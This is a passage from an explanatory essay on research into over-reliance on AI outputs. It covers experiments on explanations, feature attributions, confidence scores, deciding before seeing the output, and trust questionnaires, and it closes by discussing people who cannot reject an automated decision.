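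This also makes it hard to decide what counts as over-reliance. Suppose a system predicts that both of these borrowers will repay, the lender accepts both predictions, and only one borrower repays. By the usual definition, the lender relied on the system appropriately in one case and over-relied on it in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by expected performance, so that a person should accept an output when, given what she knows, she can expect the system to do better than she would. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the system is right 99.999 per cent of the time, her reliance is appropriate even in the rare case where the system is wrong.

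A user can know more about a system than its overall record. An experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because she knows it tends to fail there. A doctor who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive results and check the negative ones closely.

Their definition is fairer to the person deciding but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well she and the system would each do on that kind of case. It can also be too lenient. A doctor who has good reason to think a biased model is sound relies on it appropriately by this definition, even though her patient gets the wrong treatment. Counting how many wrong outputs people accept is still useful in experiments with known answers and many cases, where luck tends to even out.

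### What it costs to check

People may not check an output even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The researchers tested this in five online maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and software that was right 80 per cent of the time named one. When the software was wrong, its route went through a wall.

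The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. When people saw only the software's answer, they accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Drawing the route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. In a small maze, a person can find the exit about as quickly as they can check the route. Fok and Weld list these experiments as a single success, although the explanation had no clear benefit at two of the three sizes.

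Some people instead got the route as a written list, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the line but took much more effort to follow through the maze, and it worked no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

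Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make mistakes impossible to miss by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these routes accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an output once they know it is wrong, but the design has little practical use, because software that can detect when a route crosses a wall could instead withhold the answer or look for another route.

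These results help explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people answered questions about a passage using written explanations that took about as much effort to read as the passage itself. The results also suggest that designers could time people doing the task alone and then time them checking the explanation. If the times are similar, the explanation probably won't reduce over-reliance. However, mazes are unusually easy to check, and doctors have far more at stake than 50 cents and often have far less time.

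### A price formula that anyone could read

A complete explanation of how a system works does not always help people catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw its whole formula, while others saw only which facts it used.

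The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked well enough for ordinary apartments. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. The formula added $1.05 million for the invented apartment's bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The result was the same when another 750 people repeated the experiment with all the prices divided by ten.

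Seeing the formula made people worse at catching the mistake, even though the formula contained the flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had too much to look at and didn't notice the strange number of bathrooms. To test this, they gave some people a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Among them, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

The result fits Fok and Weld's theory. Someone with the formula can check the model's arithmetic, but not whether the apartment is worth that price. The model was very simple and the participants weren't estate agents, so an expert might have spotted the problem at once. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will find a flaw because a company has disclosed it.

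### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Feature attributions sometimes give people something to check. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which 218 people rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a software estimate of the applicant's suitability. The estimate was accurate for three applicants, and the researchers made it 40 per cent too low for the other three. They counted an estimate as accurate if it matched the judgement of six graduate students in psychology, which is a fairly modest standard.

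Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much the applicant's experience, education, grades, computer skills and English had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade and English lowering the score, but the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English, so anyone who compared the two could have seen that something was wrong.

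People noticed that the low scores were odd. On average, their own ratings were about 27 points away from the inaccurate scores and about 15 points away from the accurate ones. But people who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so another experiment should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

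The charts also made people feel they understood the software better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale). People may have taken the charts as a sign that the software had considered the right things. This result doesn't fit a simple version of Fok and Weld's theory well, since the charts did make it possible to catch the mistakes. It makes more sense if effort matters, because comparing five bars with a CV takes more work than accepting a neat chart.

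### Quiz players with two AI teammates

The best recent evidence for explanations that people can check comes from the quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In these tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On the questions relevant here, a team agreed on an answer without help, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team could keep its answer, take one of the AI answers or give a new one.

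One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered "carbon" with 93 per cent confidence. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87 per cent confidence, so a team that relied on the confidence scores would have chosen the wrong answer. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 can check that the answer is number 7, nitrogen.

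| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer every time, picked with perfect foresight | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing the AI answers | 81.7% |

This is clear complementary performance. The teams did slightly better than someone who always knew which AI answer to pick, because the teams were sometimes right when both systems were wrong. The question writers deliberately looked for questions that suited people and AI differently, so the gain may be smaller in everyday work.

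Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Fok and Weld would expect this, since players can check a clue against what they know. However, Gor and colleagues didn't assign the explanations at random, so the citations may not have caused the improvement. Systems that cite clues may also be more accurate, or may cite them mainly on easier questions.

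The explanations can't account for most of the teams' success either. Players gave an explanation as the reason for only 4.4 per cent of their decisions about revising an answer, while 54.8 per cent followed agreement between the AI systems. They also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the wording of the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. A system could therefore persuade people by quoting the question a lot, even if the quotations don't support its answer.

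### The average effect across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

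On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. It mattered much more whether people or AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

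Some explanations may help even if the average effect is zero. If most experiments used explanations that nobody could check, a few useful ones would barely change the average. The analysis is therefore evidence against adding explanations indiscriminately, but not against Fok and Weld's theory.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included how the AI performed alone, so the second figure is less certain. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

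This time, experiments with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but the analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. More importantly, beating people alone is easier than beating whichever is better, the person or the AI. When the AI is better, explanations can produce a gain over people alone by persuading them to accept more of its outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and beating the better of the two. They did find one for experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task.

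### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right, without giving a reason. In principle, this can be enough to help a person decide which outputs to accept. Suppose a system gives 100 answers and gets 80 right. Its confidence score is 98 per cent for 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62 per cent for the other 50, of which 31 are right. A person who is right 76 per cent of the time accepts the first 50 answers and works out the other 50 herself. She can expect to get 49 + 38 = 87 right, more than she or the system would alone. This assumes that she does as well on the uncertain cases as on the rest, although they may be harder for her too.

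This only works if the scores are accurate, and they often aren't. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports a 90 per cent chance of rain on days when it rains only 70 per cent of the time. Developers can correct such scores by comparing past predictions with what happened. But the corrected scores, like overall accuracy figures, may still be wrong for a particular group.

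Accurate scores may also make little difference to what people do. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 people how likely they were to approve a loan. Correcting the model's scores barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them. People tend to treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were lower, so the researchers then made the corrected scores more extreme, and decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely.

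With this method, the number on the screen is no longer accurate. If the software shows 90 per cent when the real chance is 80, it will mislead anyone who takes the figure literally. People can also follow a prediction more closely without making better decisions. A lender that used this method would need to explain to a regulator why it showed its staff figures it knew to be wrong.

Confidence scores from different systems are hard to compare, as the question about boron and fluorine shows. When quiz teams gave a confidence score as the reason for their choice, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. Confidence scores are quick to read, but a wrong one gives the reader no clue to the mistake.

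### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated prices before Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues introduced the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar people had in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms because nothing else was competing for their attention. This compares separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test.

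Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think harder, for example by having them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones. In a yes/no task, someone who rejects four more wrong outputs and four more right ones ends up with the same score after more work. The participants also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably choose one that people do worse with.

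Deciding first can also make people too attached to their answer. The quiz teams always answered before seeing the AI systems' suggestions. When a correct AI answer would have helped, they failed to take it up only 3.9 per cent of the time overall. But when their wrong answer matched one system's and the other system was right, they failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. A hospital that shows doctors two AI opinions after they have formed their own could have the same problem.

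Most studies of appropriate reliance have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. If answering first makes people more alert to mistakes, these studies will underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

Deciding first seems most worthwhile when mistakes are serious and the person is good at the task. It makes less sense for someone much less accurate than the system, because their first answer will often be wrong and they may then defend it.

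### Why trust questionnaires can't measure calibration

Many studies measure trust by asking people to rate it, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose explanations raise the average rating from 4 to 5. This is probably an improvement if people had been rejecting many right outputs, but probably harmful if they had been accepting many wrong ones. The rating is the same in both cases because the questionnaire doesn't record which outputs were right. There is also no way to convert a 5 out of 7 into a probability and compare it with the system's accuracy.

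People's ratings also often don't match their behaviour. In both of Nizri and colleagues' experiments, trust ratings didn't differ significantly between four versions of the scores, although decisions followed some versions more closely than others. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the model when they saw the two-fact formula than when they saw eight facts and no formula, but they didn't follow the model more closely. In the study of job applicants, explanations kept people closer to wrong scores but didn't change how much they said they trusted the software, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the harm.

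A questionnaire can add useful information, for example about whether doctors will agree to use the software, but it can't replace a record of which outputs were right and which ones people accepted.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has focused too much on building trust through explanations produced after the fact. They want qualified experts to test systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, whether or not anyone can explain how the systems work.

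This would help a hospital decide which model to buy, but a doctor still has to decide about each patient, even if she knows that experts have tested the system.

### People who can't reject the output

Fok and Weld's theory concerns people who act on advice, and the experiments that support it all involved people who could accept or reject an answer. A refused tenant or an accused student can't do that, so these experiments don't test whether the theory applies to them. It is reasonable to infer that it does for checking inputs. A tenant who sees a debt listed under her name can recognise that it isn't hers, much as a reader can recognise Einstein's birthplace, although finding the mistake doesn't reverse the decision.

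Older research on groups of people, which Fok and Weld also discuss, may be a better guide to what she needs next. Psychologists found that a group tends to adopt one member's correct answer if four conditions hold:

1. The members agree on the terms and rules of the problem.
2. They have enough information to solve it.
3. Those who couldn't solve it themselves can recognise a correct solution.
4. The member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

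A doctor using AI needs evidence that the software's answer is right, but a person affected by a decision may already know the right answer and need to prove it to the organisation. A student can usually prove that a source in her work was missed, because she and her teacher share a marking scheme and the teacher can see the source on the page. Mary Louis had a long record of paying her rent, but the company that refused her hadn't agreed that this record counted as evidence.
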